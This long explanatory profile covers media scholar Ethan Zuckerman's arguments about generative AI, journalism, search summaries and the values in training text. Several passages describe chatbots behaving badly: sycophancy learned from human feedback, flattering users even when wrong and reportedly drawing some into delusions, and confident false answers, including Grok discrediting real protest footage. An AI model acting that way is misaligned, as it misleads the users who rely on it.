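# Ethan Zuckerman on generative AI, synthetic content and democracy

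## Who Ethan Zuckerman is and how he approaches AI

Ethan Zuckerman is an American media scholar who studies how communication technologies shape democracy. He is an associate professor of public policy, communication and information at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he founded and directs the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, a research centre on online services run for civic benefit rather than profit. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, much of his writing has dealt with how artificial intelligence affects news, whose values it carries, and who controls it.

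### Career

Zuckerman came to the subject from the internet business. In the 1990s he helped found Tripod.com, one of the first sites where ordinary people could publish their own pages, and he admits on his website to having introduced the pop-up advertisement. In 2000 he started Geekcorps, which sent volunteer technicians to developing countries, mostly in West Africa. He then founded Global Voices with Rebecca MacKinnon, a community of bloggers and translators whose work covers more than 150 countries, according to McGill University. He ran the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2011 until 2020, when he moved to Amherst.

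He has also written a monthly column on the social effects of information technology for the British magazine Prospect since December 2021. By July 2026, Prospect's *Ethan Zuckerman* page listed 50 pieces, with titles on topics from Elon Musk's quarrel with Wikipedia to the case for national AI systems.

In June 2027 Zuckerman will take up a chair in the "digital public sphere" at McGill University's Max Bell School of Public Policy in Montreal. McGill named him on 27 August 2026 as one of six new research chairs, for whom the Canadian government is giving the university $52 million over eight years (McGill University, 2026). *The social media landscape looks grim* (DeWolf, 2026) reports that he explained the move in October 2026, in a public conversation with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. He said that politics had entered American research funding and that restrictions on international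 exchange kept out the people he wanted to work with.

### The basic terms

Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Of these, large language models matter most to Zuckerman. They learn to predict what comes next in a passage by processing an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the open web. They answer a question piece by piece, each time predicting a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

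In *Civic Information Architecture*, an essay for the journal Daedalus, Zuckerman (2026) describes language models as extrapolating from patterns in existing text. He adds that chatbots seem likely to replace search engines. Both points are important to his arguments. If models extrapolate, it matters who wrote the text they learned from. The owner of a chatbot also gains some control over what people learn when they use it to find out what is going on.

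In *AIxDemocracy*, a talk he gave to a student-run conference at Amherst in April 2025, Zuckerman defines the "public sphere" as the space in which people learn what is happening in the world, debate what to do about it and organise to act. He thinks democracy depends on the public sphere, which for most of its history has been a set of media rather than a physical place. He uses "digital public infrastructure" to mean a public sphere that citizens would build deliberately, made up of social networks, search tools and other online services that exist for civic benefit, as public broadcasters do.

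### From the agora to the internet

Zuckerman teaches a course called "Defending Democracy in a Digital World" and admits that it is really a history class. He also approaches AI through history, asking how earlier democracies and their communication technologies shaped each other.

In Athens the technology was speech, and debate included whoever came to the agora, a public square that was also a market, a holy site and a place of entertainment. The American colonies could not copy this because they stretched a thousand miles from Boston to Charleston and no square could hold all their citizens. The founders of the new republic built a postal system instead. It served remote farms as well as cities, carried newspapers and pamphlets of every political view, and made newspapers extremely cheap to receive. In 1830 the post office provided three quarters of civilian federal jobs.

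This system carried a fiercely partisan press. Zuckerman points out that parties grew out of newspapers. Neutral reporting arrived with cheap mass-market papers, because a publisher could sell more copies if both Democrats and Republicans would buy them. He credits Joseph Pulitzer and William Randolph Hearst with discovering this, which compresses the history, since the first penny papers appeared in the 1830s, half a century before either man owned a paper in New York. Low prices also created a market for papers in immigrants' own languages and for material aimed at women and children.

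Broadcasting, by contrast, had technical limits that let only a few speakers reach enormous audiences in their homes. Franklin Roosevelt used his "fireside chats" to build a personal bond with millions of people. Propagandists in Europe used the same intimacy, and Americans who saw this began to ask for a rough balance between political parties on the air.

The internet then let almost anyone look for an audience. Zuckerman credits it with Black Lives Matter and Me Too, and with making the podcaster Joe Rogan a power broker. It spread knowledge widely but also let people pick their own facts, so Americans may no longer share one reality when they argue about politics.

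This is a quick sketch from a lecture, but it contains a pattern that helps explain his later proposals. In his telling, the republic's founders designed the postal system to make democracy work, while neutral news came from a sales strategy and the concentration of broadcasting came from the physics of radio. Democracies have sometimes had to build the kind of public sphere they wanted, and have otherwise accepted what the market and technology produced.

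### Radio and the ten-year window

Zuckerman uses the history of radio to argue against what he calls technodeterminism. This is the view that inventions follow their own logic and societies adapt, so nobody chooses what a technology does.

Zuckerman dates the arrival of radio to 1912, and countries used the same equipment in different ways. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used it for propaganda. Britain created a public broadcaster, which he says preserved local languages, brought in news from around the world and grounded political debate in a common set of facts. The United States relied on private stations funded by advertising, a model he names in the talk but does not describe. He says the American, British and Soviet models took about ten years to establish and still have effects today. He concludes that societies have a choice and must make it quickly.

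The ten years are a rule of thumb. Regular broadcasting to the public began around 1920 rather than in 1912, though the British and American systems still took shape within a decade of 1920. Germany fits less well, because the Nazis took over a radio system in 1933 that the Weimar Republic had already organised, and the arrangements made in radio's first decade did not stop them. In the United States, a late move towards public broadcasting proved fragile. Congress began funding it through a dedicated corporation only in 1967, and as Zuckerman recounts in the Daedalus essay, that corporation closed in January 2026 after the Trump administration withdrew its money. The early years seem to matter a great deal, but a determined government can still undo the arrangements made then.

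Eric Gordon, a media scholar who also spoke at the Amherst conference, raised a different objection. In the same talk, Zuckerman had suggested that AI is by nature a "conservative" technology, one that pulls society back towards the past in its training text. Gordon asked how that could be true if radio had no fixed politics. Zuckerman replied that a technology leans in certain directions because of what it makes easy, and that people have a fairly short period in which to steer it. This is a reasonable middle position, but it makes the length of that period crucial. A reader who commented on the published talk thought we would be lucky to get ten weeks with AI.

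Zuckerman finds some comfort in comparing AI with social media. He writes in Daedalus that public debate about Facebook and its rivals reached beyond experts only about a decade into the platforms' spread. Before then, talk of a "Facebook revolution" in Egypt had offset worries about surveillance and polarisation. By the time Australia and France moved to keep children and younger teenagers off the platforms, an entire generation had grown up on them. Public debate about AI began almost at once. Counting ten years from ChatGPT's release, the window would stay open until about 2032.

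### The assumption underneath: AI as normal technology

The comparison with radio works only if AI is the same sort of thing as radio. Zuckerman states this assumption openly in the April 2025 talk. He takes it from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and had published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* the week before the talk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in Zuckerman's summary, that AI may transform society as electricity and the internet did, but that it is not magic. Their essay describes present AI, makes predictions about the near future and proposes ways to regulate the technology. They distinguish between what AI can do in principle, the products that companies build with it, and the adoption of those products by institutions and the public, which they expect to take decades. They consider two scenarios unlikely and less worthy of attention.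 In one, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) makes most jobs obsolete and forces governments to pay everyone a basic income. In the other, superintelligent machines exterminate humanity. Zuckerman sets both aside as "fun to think about, but unlikely to happen".

Zuckerman's examples of useful AI are deliberately ordinary. Santi Garces, the chief information officer of Boston, uses generative AI to turn the legalistic minutes of city council meetings into 20-word descriptions. He made them for blind residents who use screen readers, but sighted residents liked them too. At a panel Zuckerman moderated, Garces said his staff were also trying out chatbots to answer questions about city data. As he spoke, software transcribed the discussion almost perfectly, in a form that a blind panellist could have read on a handheld braille device.

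Zuckerman moves from such cases to what he calls listening at scale. Voting, polling and petitions let officials hear from more people than they could meet, and AI might extend these tools, for example by summarising thousands of phone calls to Congress into a briefing. He sees at least as much reason for caution, because a system that summarises speech well also produces it well. Citizens already receive more messages than they can take in. Some of the machine-made ones are fake, but others come from people who could not otherwise take part because of language, disability or poor schooling.

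### His view of existential risk

Zuckerman set catastrophe aside for the length of a talk without dismissing it, and his position has shifted over time. His January 2024 column for Prospect discussed two camps: "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want to develop it as fast as possible. According to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, where he is a faculty associate, he argued that the power struggle between them would define how the technology evolved. He granted that both camps sincerely thought their proposals "could affect the future of countless humans".

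By autumn 2025, Zuckerman doubted the premise both camps share, that AI will keep getting more capable. In an October column summarised by UMass Amherst (2025), he called perpetual improvement an "article of faith" among AI's supporters. He said search engines had got worse over time, and chatbots might too unless companies took more care in interpreting human feedback and incorporating it into their models. In a lecture in Copenhagen the next month, he also expressed doubts about artificial general intelligence.

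Zuckerman's Daedalus essay of August 2026 is milder. He lists a possible threat to all human life among current warnings about AI and does not dispute it. He asks for a "robust conversation" about the information environment "alongside" those on existential risk and basic income, a request that does not depend on the catastrophists being wrong.

In September 2026 he joined a Prospect podcast, Zuckerman, Halliday and Irfan's *Will artificial intelligence destroy us all?* The episode covered AI agents that had gone rogue in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and technology leaders' calls for a slowdown. His response was political, in that he does not trust the industry to regulate itself and wants local communities to have more say.

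He set out his most recent general position on 14 October 2026, at a panel in Amherst three weeks before the midterm elections, and later posted the remarks on his blog as "Upholding Democracy in the Age of AI". According to UMass Amherst's *How ‘We the People’ Can Uphold Democracy*, he introduced himself as a "cyber optimist" who had once hoped, wrongly, that blogs and social media would change who got listened to. He said he could entertain the possibility of large benefits from AI, including a cure for cancer and much better batteries for solar power. But he had "a very hard time imagining" AI bringing about a democratic future, because a few extremely wealthy companies build the most capable systems and their priorities are general intelligence and trillions of dollars. He said Americans need to decide how to build, audit and regulate AI, and which lines it must not cross.

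In April 2025 Zuckerman declined to call AI inherently plutocratic because he could imagine the opposite; in these remarks, eighteen months later, he could barely imagine it. He had also set aside general intelligence as a prediction, but he now treats it as a motive, since companies pursuing it will behave accordingly whether or not they achieve it. He made a similar change on jobs at the event with Ressa nine days later. Mass unemployment was one of the scenarios he had set aside in 2025, but DeWolf reports him saying at the event that investment in AI on the present scale can pay off only by removing a third of the human workforce. "It's the bet they say they are making," he said.

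### Does the assumption still hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the adoption of AI to take decades. Zuckerman's own remarks from the autumn of 2026 cast doubt on that. DeWolf reports that at the event with Ressa, Zuckerman said AI had gone in two years from something that might transform the public sphere to something that "has thoroughly transformed" it. If Zuckerman is right, the part of society he knows best has changed much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The technology leaders who were calling for a slowdown by September also seem to have thought the pace was abnormal.

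None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor. They allow that AI may matter as much as the internet, which also remade the public sphere. News and conversation had already moved online, where a new product meets fewer obstacles than in a hospital or a city council. And a call for a slowdown is evidence of what industry leaders fear, or want others to believe, rather than of what the machines can do. Still, machines that did the work of AI researchers would be unlike electricity or radio, because they could design their own successors. Zuckerman treated the extreme scenarios as entertainment in April 2025, but by the autumn of 2026 he was discussing rogue agents on one podcast and the loss of a third of all jobs at the recording of another.

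His arguments do not all depend on it equally. The one about concentrated power would grow stronger, since a handful of firms that owned superhuman systems would have far more control over public life than the owner of a chatbot has today. Present technology is already damaging journalism, but his warning that AI companies will eventually run out of fresh reporting to draw on depends on machines being unable to do the reporting themselves. The effect on his argument about inherited values is less clear, because a system that reasoned well beyond its training text might shed some of the text's biases or might act on them with nobody checking.

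If AI began doing its developers' work well before 2032, the ten-year window would be the first thing lost. The important choices would fall to whoever ran the laboratories at that moment, and public institutions like those Britain built for radio would hardly have had time to form.

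## What generative AI does to news, search and public trust

Zuckerman thinks AI is already damaging journalism in three ways. Synthetic content, meaning machine-made text, images, audio or video, makes evidence harder to trust. Chatbots state errors with confidence. AI summaries, the machine-written answers that search engines now place above their links, take away the readers whose visits pay for reporting. All three leave the public knowing less, but the claims rest on different evidence, and the one about summaries has by far the most.

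### Fake footage and real footage

In Prospect's *Why journalism is our best defence against confidently wrong AI* (2025), Zuckerman discusses Sora, an OpenAI app that turned typed descriptions into realistic videos, which users shared in a feed like TikTok's. Within a month of the latest version's release, OpenAI had to restrict videos of Martin Luther King Jr after users made him say vulgar and racist things and his family protested. OpenAI has since closed the app. Donald Trump has also posted fake videos, including one of himself in a crown, flying a jet over protesters and dropping excrement on them. The New York Times counted 19 fake images and videos that he posted during the 2024 campaign, and 28 more after his election.

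Zuckerman doubts that the jet video fooled anyone. In a stranger case, the footage was real. After the "No Kings" protests against Trump in October 2025, a sceptical user gave Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, screenshots of news video from Boston. Grok wrongly identified the crowd as one from a 2017 rally. Right-wing influencers then accused the protesters of lying about their numbers, and Senator Ted Cruz helped spread the accusation. Once people know that any video might be fake, one wrong answer from a chatbot can discredit genuine footage.

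This is why he treats fact-checking and news gathering as the defence. BBC Verify, a team that uses satellite images and other open sources to test whether material is authentic, began focusing on AI content in June 2025. By Zuckerman's account, roughly half its checks since then have exposed fakes and half have confirmed that real events happened. Governments may prefer to require watermarks on AI video, but he points out that people can avoid them by using open-source versions of the big models. Watermarks also wouldn't have helped with the Boston crowd, because the absence of one proves nothing. Confirming that a picture is real takes someone who was there or who can match it to a place and a date.

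These cases are vivid but few, and Zuckerman gives no measure of how far trust in real footage has fallen. He also predicted that imaginary imagery would soon influence a major election. To test that prediction, researchers would have to find out whether the imagery changed votes, which is much harder than showing that it circulated.

### Sincerity

Zuckerman had written about a different kind of trust six months earlier, in Prospect's *Learning to speak with honesty—and without AI* (2025). When a friend's mother died, Facebook offered to write his sympathy note, with a control to make it "heartfelt". Such a note might contain no false statements, but Zuckerman has trouble seeing AI-written text of this kind as "anything but insincere by definition", because nobody has meant it.

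He connects this to politics. A Democratic insider told him that voters no longer believed the party's politicians were sincere, whatever they said. Trump, meanwhile, reached young men through long, rambling podcasts such as Joe Rogan's, which feel unscripted and make listeners feel they know the host. Zuckerman recognizes that this is also a performance. Some online figures voice hateful opinions partly because admitting to them looks honest. People were faking authenticity long before AI could, and seeming authentic is a poor guide to whether someone is telling the truth.

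The phrase "by definition" goes too far, even by Zuckerman's own standards. In his Amherst talk the same month, he acknowledged that some machine-made messages come from people who could not otherwise take part. A recent immigrant who uses a chatbot to write to the council about a broken streetlight sincerely wants it fixed. Sincerity seems to depend on whether the person had something to say before the machine put it into words. Zuckerman partly concedes the point about taste, wondering whether his reaction is just middle-aged culture shock.

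### Confident errors

Zuckerman bases his claim about errors on the work of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and checks facts. In 2025 it found that chatbots answered questions about the news with falsehoods 35% of the time, roughly double the rate of a year before. NewsGuard attributes the increase to developers programming the systems to respond even when the answer was uncertain. The chatbots did not answer 31% of the questions a year earlier, but answered all of them in 2025.

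Much of the doubling comes from the bots no longer refusing to answer. If they had answered about 17% of all questions falsely the year before and declined to answer 31%, then about a quarter of the answers they gave were false. That share rose to 35%, which is a real deterioration but smaller than a doubling. NewsGuard also builds its questions around false claims already in circulation, so 35% is not the error rate for ordinary questions about the news. The disappearance of refusals supports Zuckerman best, because a reader can act sensibly on "I don't know".

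### From a summary to a missing reporter

In the Daedalus essay, Zuckerman begins his discussion of news finances by noting that newspapers produce a disproportionate share of original reporting. More Americans prefer to get news from broadcasters and social media, but a 2019 Duke University study found that newspapers produced almost half of all original stories and nearly 60% of local ones. Newspapers' finances were failing well before ChatGPT. As advertising moved to Google and Meta, American newspaper employment fell from more than 365,000 jobs in 2005 to under 100,000 in 2023.

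AI summaries answer a reader's question on the search engine's results page, so the reader has no need to click through to the newspaper. The newspaper then loses advertising revenue and employs fewer reporters, and less gets reported. AI systems depend on that reporting for recent information, so eventually they would also be unable to answer questions about current events. Zuckerman thinks the first stages could happen quickly, and borrows Hemingway's line about a man who went bankrupt "gradually, and then suddenly".

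He adds in the October column that AI also squeezes publishers from the other side, because it lets people fill the web with cheap pages that look useful to a search engine and bury original work. (What happens when models learn from such pages is a separate problem.)

The link in this chain between lost advertising and lost reporters is very well established, but the final step, in which AI is left with no news at all, is more doubtful. AI companies need fresh news and have money, so they would have a reason to pay for it if they saw the supply failing. Amazon already pays the New York Times $20m to $25m a year. However, each company would rather a competitor paid, and a deal with the Times does nothing for a town whose paper has closed. AI is more likely to end up well informed about Washington but with nothing to draw on about the local school board.

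### What Pew measured

Zuckerman cites Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) for the loss of clicks. Pew examined 68,879 different Google searches from March 2025, taken from the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. Its researchers ran each search again in April, and 18% produced an AI summary.

People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. Zuckerman's essay gives these as percentages of users, but Pew counted visits, and a person who ignored the links in one search may well have clicked one in the next.

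The comparison with 15% is essential because most searches lead to no click on a result anyway, but it is imperfect. Summaries appeared on only 8% of one- or two-word searches but on 53% of those with ten words or more, and they were common on questions. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not want to visit a website, with or without AI. Pew's figures therefore cannot separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the question. Google made a similar objection, saying Pew had used a "skewed queryset" that did not represent search traffic.

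### Where the 79% comes from

Zuckerman also writes that a site Google ranked first for a query might lose 79% of its traffic once a summary appears. He cites The Guardian's *AI summaries cause ‘devastating’ drop in audiences, online news media told* (2025), which draws on an analysis by Authoritas, a search analytics company. The analysis was part of a complaint about Google to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. A Google spokesperson called it "inaccurate and based on flawed assumptions and analysis", and said the company had seen no dramatic drop in overall web traffic. Publishers respond that Google will not give them the data to check.

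A page that gets 100,000 visits a month from search would keep 21,000 after a 79% loss, but only if every visit came from queries where the page used to rank first and now sits below a summary. Authoritas's average losses were smaller. Brooker (2025) reports in *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds* that when a summary appeared, publishers' click rates fell by 47.5% on desktop computers and 37.7% on phones, and that summaries appeared for only about 12% of the 3,500 news-related search terms in the study. If a news site had 100,000 search visits spread evenly over such terms, and lost 47.5% of the visits where a summary appeared, it would keep about 94,000.

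So the 79% figure applies to a single page in the worst position and is a poor guide to a newspaper's total traffic. But the 12% figure dates from April 2025, and Authoritas expected it to rise.

### The 2026 experiment

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides better evidence. The two economists recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer to install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every AI summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual. Because the groups were assigned at random, the kind of question people asked could not explain the difference between them, which removes the main weakness of Pew's comparison.

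The first draft put the loss of clicks at 38%, which was later revised to 39.8%. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) gives the underlying numbers. About 41% of searches produced a summary. On those searches, clicks to outside websites fell from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, and the share with no click to any website rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on advertisements did not change, so Google kept its income from these pages.

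Google had also argued that AI sends websites fewer but better clicks. Agarwal and Sen checked how long people stayed on the sites they reached and how often they left at once, and found no difference between the groups. People who saw summaries also did not report that searching was easier or the results better, but they were surveyed only at the end of the two weeks, and people may not notice saving a few seconds at a time.

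At these rates, the site with 100,000 evenly spread visits would keep about 84,000. Losing about 16% is serious for a business with thin margins, but it is far less than 79%. The experiment covered all kinds of websites and left out phones. For news, Columbia Journalism Review cites figures from the data firm Similarweb showing that the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after Google launched its summaries in May 2024.

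University of Washington researchers found a smaller effect, putting Wikipedia's loss of search visits at only about 5%, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Their figure may be lower partly because it covers all of Wikipedia's search visits, including those from searches with no summary. Clicks were also declining before AI summaries, and Google had long answered questions on its own page. According to figures in The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), 49% of Google searches ended without a click in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026.

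Forecasts of collapse need more caution. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) describes a study commissioned by a British publishers' trade body. Visits from Google to eight publishing groups fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The prediction that they will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that the same fall repeats for ten quarters. That is possible, but one quarter's fall is weak evidence for it.

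### Licences, fair use and the courts

As a remedy, Zuckerman suggests something like a compulsory licence, which is a legal right to use copyrighted work without the owner's permission, at a price set by law or by a public body. American musicians already record cover versions under one. AI companies could likewise use news articles without permission but would have to pay the news industry.

He prefers this to private deals because few publishers can get one. Even for the New York Times, Amazon's payment equals only 4% or 5% of annual advertising revenue, and most local papers have nothing to bargain with. Australia offers a partial precedent. A 2021 law there made platforms negotiate payments to news organisations, and scholars estimate that it moves about A$200m a year into journalism. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta responded by blocking news on its platforms. An AI company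 could also exclude news, but a chatbot without information about current events would be a worse product, whereas Facebook works well enough without news.

A compulsory licence has drawbacks for publishers too. They would lose the right to refuse, and somebody would have to decide what an article is worth and who counts as a publisher. Agarwal and Sen add that a payment replaces advertising income but not the visits that help newspapers turn passing readers into subscribers. They also warn that licensing could leave publishers heavily dependent on Google.

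The opposing legal argument is that AI companies owe nothing for training. American copyright law allows "fair use" of a work without payment, and courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. AI companies say that training a model to learn patterns from millions of articles is different from publishing them. Zuckerman accepts that courts may agree, and says this would weaken publishers' hopes of licensing income. Congress could still create a compulsory licence after such a ruling, but publishers would have lost their main leverage, the threat of suing over training.

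The New York Times brought the leading case against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers have joined it with their own suits. The US government has backed the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that as of early November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a decision on fair use without a full trial.

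A ruling on training may not settle the question of summaries, because a model could learn from an article lawfully and then produce an answer that replaces it. Agarwal and Sen think their results may bear on market harm, but they say they have not shown any particular summary to be unfair.

Publishers have used competition law to challenge AI summaries, so far with little success in the United States. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally monopolised search, declined to give publishers a way to keep their work out of Google's AI products. He had heard no testimony from a publisher, and wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". On 30 September 2026 he dismissed suits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. According to Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, he observed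 that the claims rested on an "expectation" rather than an agreement with Google. For two decades websites had let Google index their pages and Google had sent them visitors, but nobody had promised that this would continue.

Radsch, who runs a media centre at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, hopes the new experiment will carry more weight with regulators in the European Union, Britain, Brazil and India. The British authority would let publishers opt out of AI summaries. This would give them control but probably wouldn't bring them readers, because a summary based on someone else's article would still appear at the top of the page.

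### "Chatbots may not get better"

In Prospect's *Chatbots may not get better. Look at how search engines got worse* (2025), Zuckerman explained why he doubts that chatbots are about to become reliable. If they were, some of the problems above would matter less.

Zuckerman first borrows an argument from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought that the gains in capability from adding more data and computing power might be levelling off. He then makes his own argument, that chatbots can learn to flatter because they are trained partly on human feedback. Developers pay people to compare answers and pick the better one, adjust the model to favour the chosen answers, and later learn from how customers behave. But people like agreement and compliments, and spend more time with a chatbot that supplies them. A company that treats this preference as a sign of quality will train its model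 to flatter even when the flattering answer is wrong, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Zuckerman says that at its worst, sycophancy appears to draw users into delusions, and he cites a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died after reportedly discussing suicide with ChatGPT.

Zuckerman uses the same reasoning when he compares AI with search. He thinks searching the web got worse even though Google's servers and algorithms improved for years, because marketers learned to manipulate each new version. When Google began to favour Reddit for its authentic voices, marketers posted their links there. Marketers now sell courses on getting marketing material into chatbots' answers. Owners can also use their power over a platform to make a model worse on purpose, as Zuckerman accuses Musk of doing with Grok to suit Musk's politics.

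The levelling off in AI capability that Zuckerman considered possible in his column did not happen. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which was allowed to use tools. Part of that rise came before Zuckerman wrote the column. Marcus's narrower point about scale alone is harder to judge, because developers have changed their methods as well as their scale.

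Before the 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Claude. Anthropic says some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's answers.

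Knowing when a polling station closes doesn't take a doctorate, but the answer varies by place and changes between elections. A model that has learned last year's rule can repeat it fluently. The exam asks questions whose answers don't change, so a high score is a poor guide to whether a model will make this kind of error. A single test in one month also cannot show whether chatbots are getting better or worse at answering such questions.

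Zuckerman's argument about incentives holds up best, though in a narrower form than he gave it. In fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for being right whether or not users like the reply, and spammers can do little to corrupt a proof. Politics and news offer fewer such checks. Chatbots still learn partly from what users like on these subjects, and they often draw on the same web that marketers have spent twenty years learning to manipulate.

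### Summaries that help

Zuckerman does not object to all AI summaries, and he admires the 20-word ones of Boston's council meetings. Boston pays for its minutes whether or not anybody reads them, so the city loses nothing when residents read only the summary. But a newspaper that sends a reporter to the same meeting needs people to read the article. A 20-word summary also has no room to explain why a councillor changed her vote.

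He allows for a larger benefit in listening at scale, which Eric Gordon calls "generative listening". Gordon points out that governments collect an enormous amount of information about what citizens think but seldom let it shape their decisions. AI could make that material usable, even when it comes in several languages. New Jersey has tried a related approach, using an online platform called All Our Ideas to gather residents' hopes and fears about AI at work. This produced a ranked list of concerns for the state to consider as it set policy.

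Zuckerman warns that machines can produce speech as easily as they process it. If officials rely on AI summaries of public comments, a lobbyist can use AI to write 50,000 comments, and the summary will present them as public opinion. Checking that each comment comes from a real resident would help, but every check also discourages some of the people Gordon most wants to hear from. Even an accurate summary would not resolve his original complaint, because an official who ignored the comments can ignore the summary too.

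## The argument that language models lock in the values of their training text

A chatbot can get its facts right and still reflect the outlook of the people who wrote its training text. Zuckerman has argued since April 2025 that this makes language models a "conservative" technology, and that they may lock in today's values.

In his Amherst talk, Zuckerman uses "conservative" to mean attached to the past, not Republican. He has in mind the attachment of people who warn that a society loses something essential when it moves too far from its history. A language model can lean left and still be conservative in this sense, because it extrapolates from existing documents and so may pull new writing back towards old habits. His trivial example is the em dash, which he says was going out of style until chatbots revived it. Pronouns worry him more. Writers once used "he" for a person of unknown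 gender, then "he or she", and many now use "they", but that usage is still new to the training text. He asks whether machine-written prose will drag the language back.

### Gramsci and common sense

Zuckerman developed the claim in a lecture at the University of Copenhagen in November 2025, which he published as *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025). Antonio Gramsci led the Italian Communist Party until Mussolini's government imprisoned him in 1926. In his prison notebooks he tried to explain why a revolution had succeeded in Russia while similar protests in Turin's factories had ended in fascism.

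In Zuckerman's telling, the Russians won a "war of manoeuvre", a quick seizure of power. They succeeded because war and famine had weakened the state and most Russians were illiterate peasants who had little contact with media or official culture. Italian capitalism had a further defence, which Gramsci called cultural hegemony. Schools, newspapers and the church presented the existing order as natural, until even the people it harmed took it for common sense. Overcoming cultural hegemony requires a "war of position", the slow work of building a culture in which a different order seems natural.

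Hegemony needs constant upkeep, and Zuckerman fears that AI will automate it. His argument has four premises:

1. Language models pick up values from their training text.
2. People in rich Western countries, and English speakers above all, wrote far more than their share of that text.
3. Once a model has absorbed these values, its owner finds them hard to change.
4. What models write becomes training text for later models, and automated moderation affects what people can post.

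He concludes that existing values will become harder and harder to displace.

### Do the values come from the text?

Language models can pick up stereotypes that nobody explicitly taught them, such as that nurses are women. Zuckerman reports that a model completing a sentence about a woman is three to six times as likely to give her a stereotypically female job as a stereotypically male one. He also cites research on C4, a collection of hundreds of millions of web documents that many developers have used for training. The researchers asked questions such as which of two students, an Arab woman or a Jewish woman, was a bad driver, without giving any evidence about either. They found a bias in favour of the Jewish characters. The gap was smaller with New York Times text and disappeared with text from Al Jazeera, which suggests that the choice of documents matters.

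But some of a model's values may come from what developers do after training it on web text, when they train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites work by David Rozado, who found that chatbots lean left on political questionnaires, while the same models are comparatively neutral before this extra training. The philosopher Thilo Hagendorff has suggested that this happens because developers want a model to be harmless, fair and faithful to evidence, and those aims overlap with progressive morality.

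Rozado's result is hard to interpret. A model without the extra training continues text rather than answering questions. If it is asked for the capital of France, it may well produce another quiz question. A neutral score on a questionnaire could therefore mean that the model has no political leaning, or that it isn't answering the questions. Values probably come from both the training text and the extra training. Developers chose whatever values come from the extra training, and could choose different ones.

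### Whose text it is

Zuckerman looked up his own blog in C4 and found that it supplies about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), making it the 42,458th largest source. Wikipedia is second and the New York Times fourth. Global Voices, which he co-founded to bring the rest of the world into the conversation, ranks 876th. He finds his own rank uncomfortably high, but one blog is a tiny part of a collection that size, and it matters more how many of the other contributors resemble him.

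Such people are called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Joseph Henrich and colleagues coined the term to criticise psychologists who studied American undergraduates and drew conclusions about humanity. Mohammad Atari, who now works at Amherst with Zuckerman, applied the idea to AI. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with suitable data, the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of -0.70. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence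 "I am...", GPT favoured personal traits, as WEIRD people do, while people elsewhere are more likely to mention family and social roles.

Zuckerman describes this as a test of several language models, but Atari and colleagues tested only OpenAI's. They inferred that the training text was the likely cause but didn't test this. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, later found the same tilt in five versions of GPT, which they placed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Using other languages doesn't seem to remove the tilt, since Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) questioned a multilingual model in several languages and found that its moral judgements still matched WEIRD countries best.

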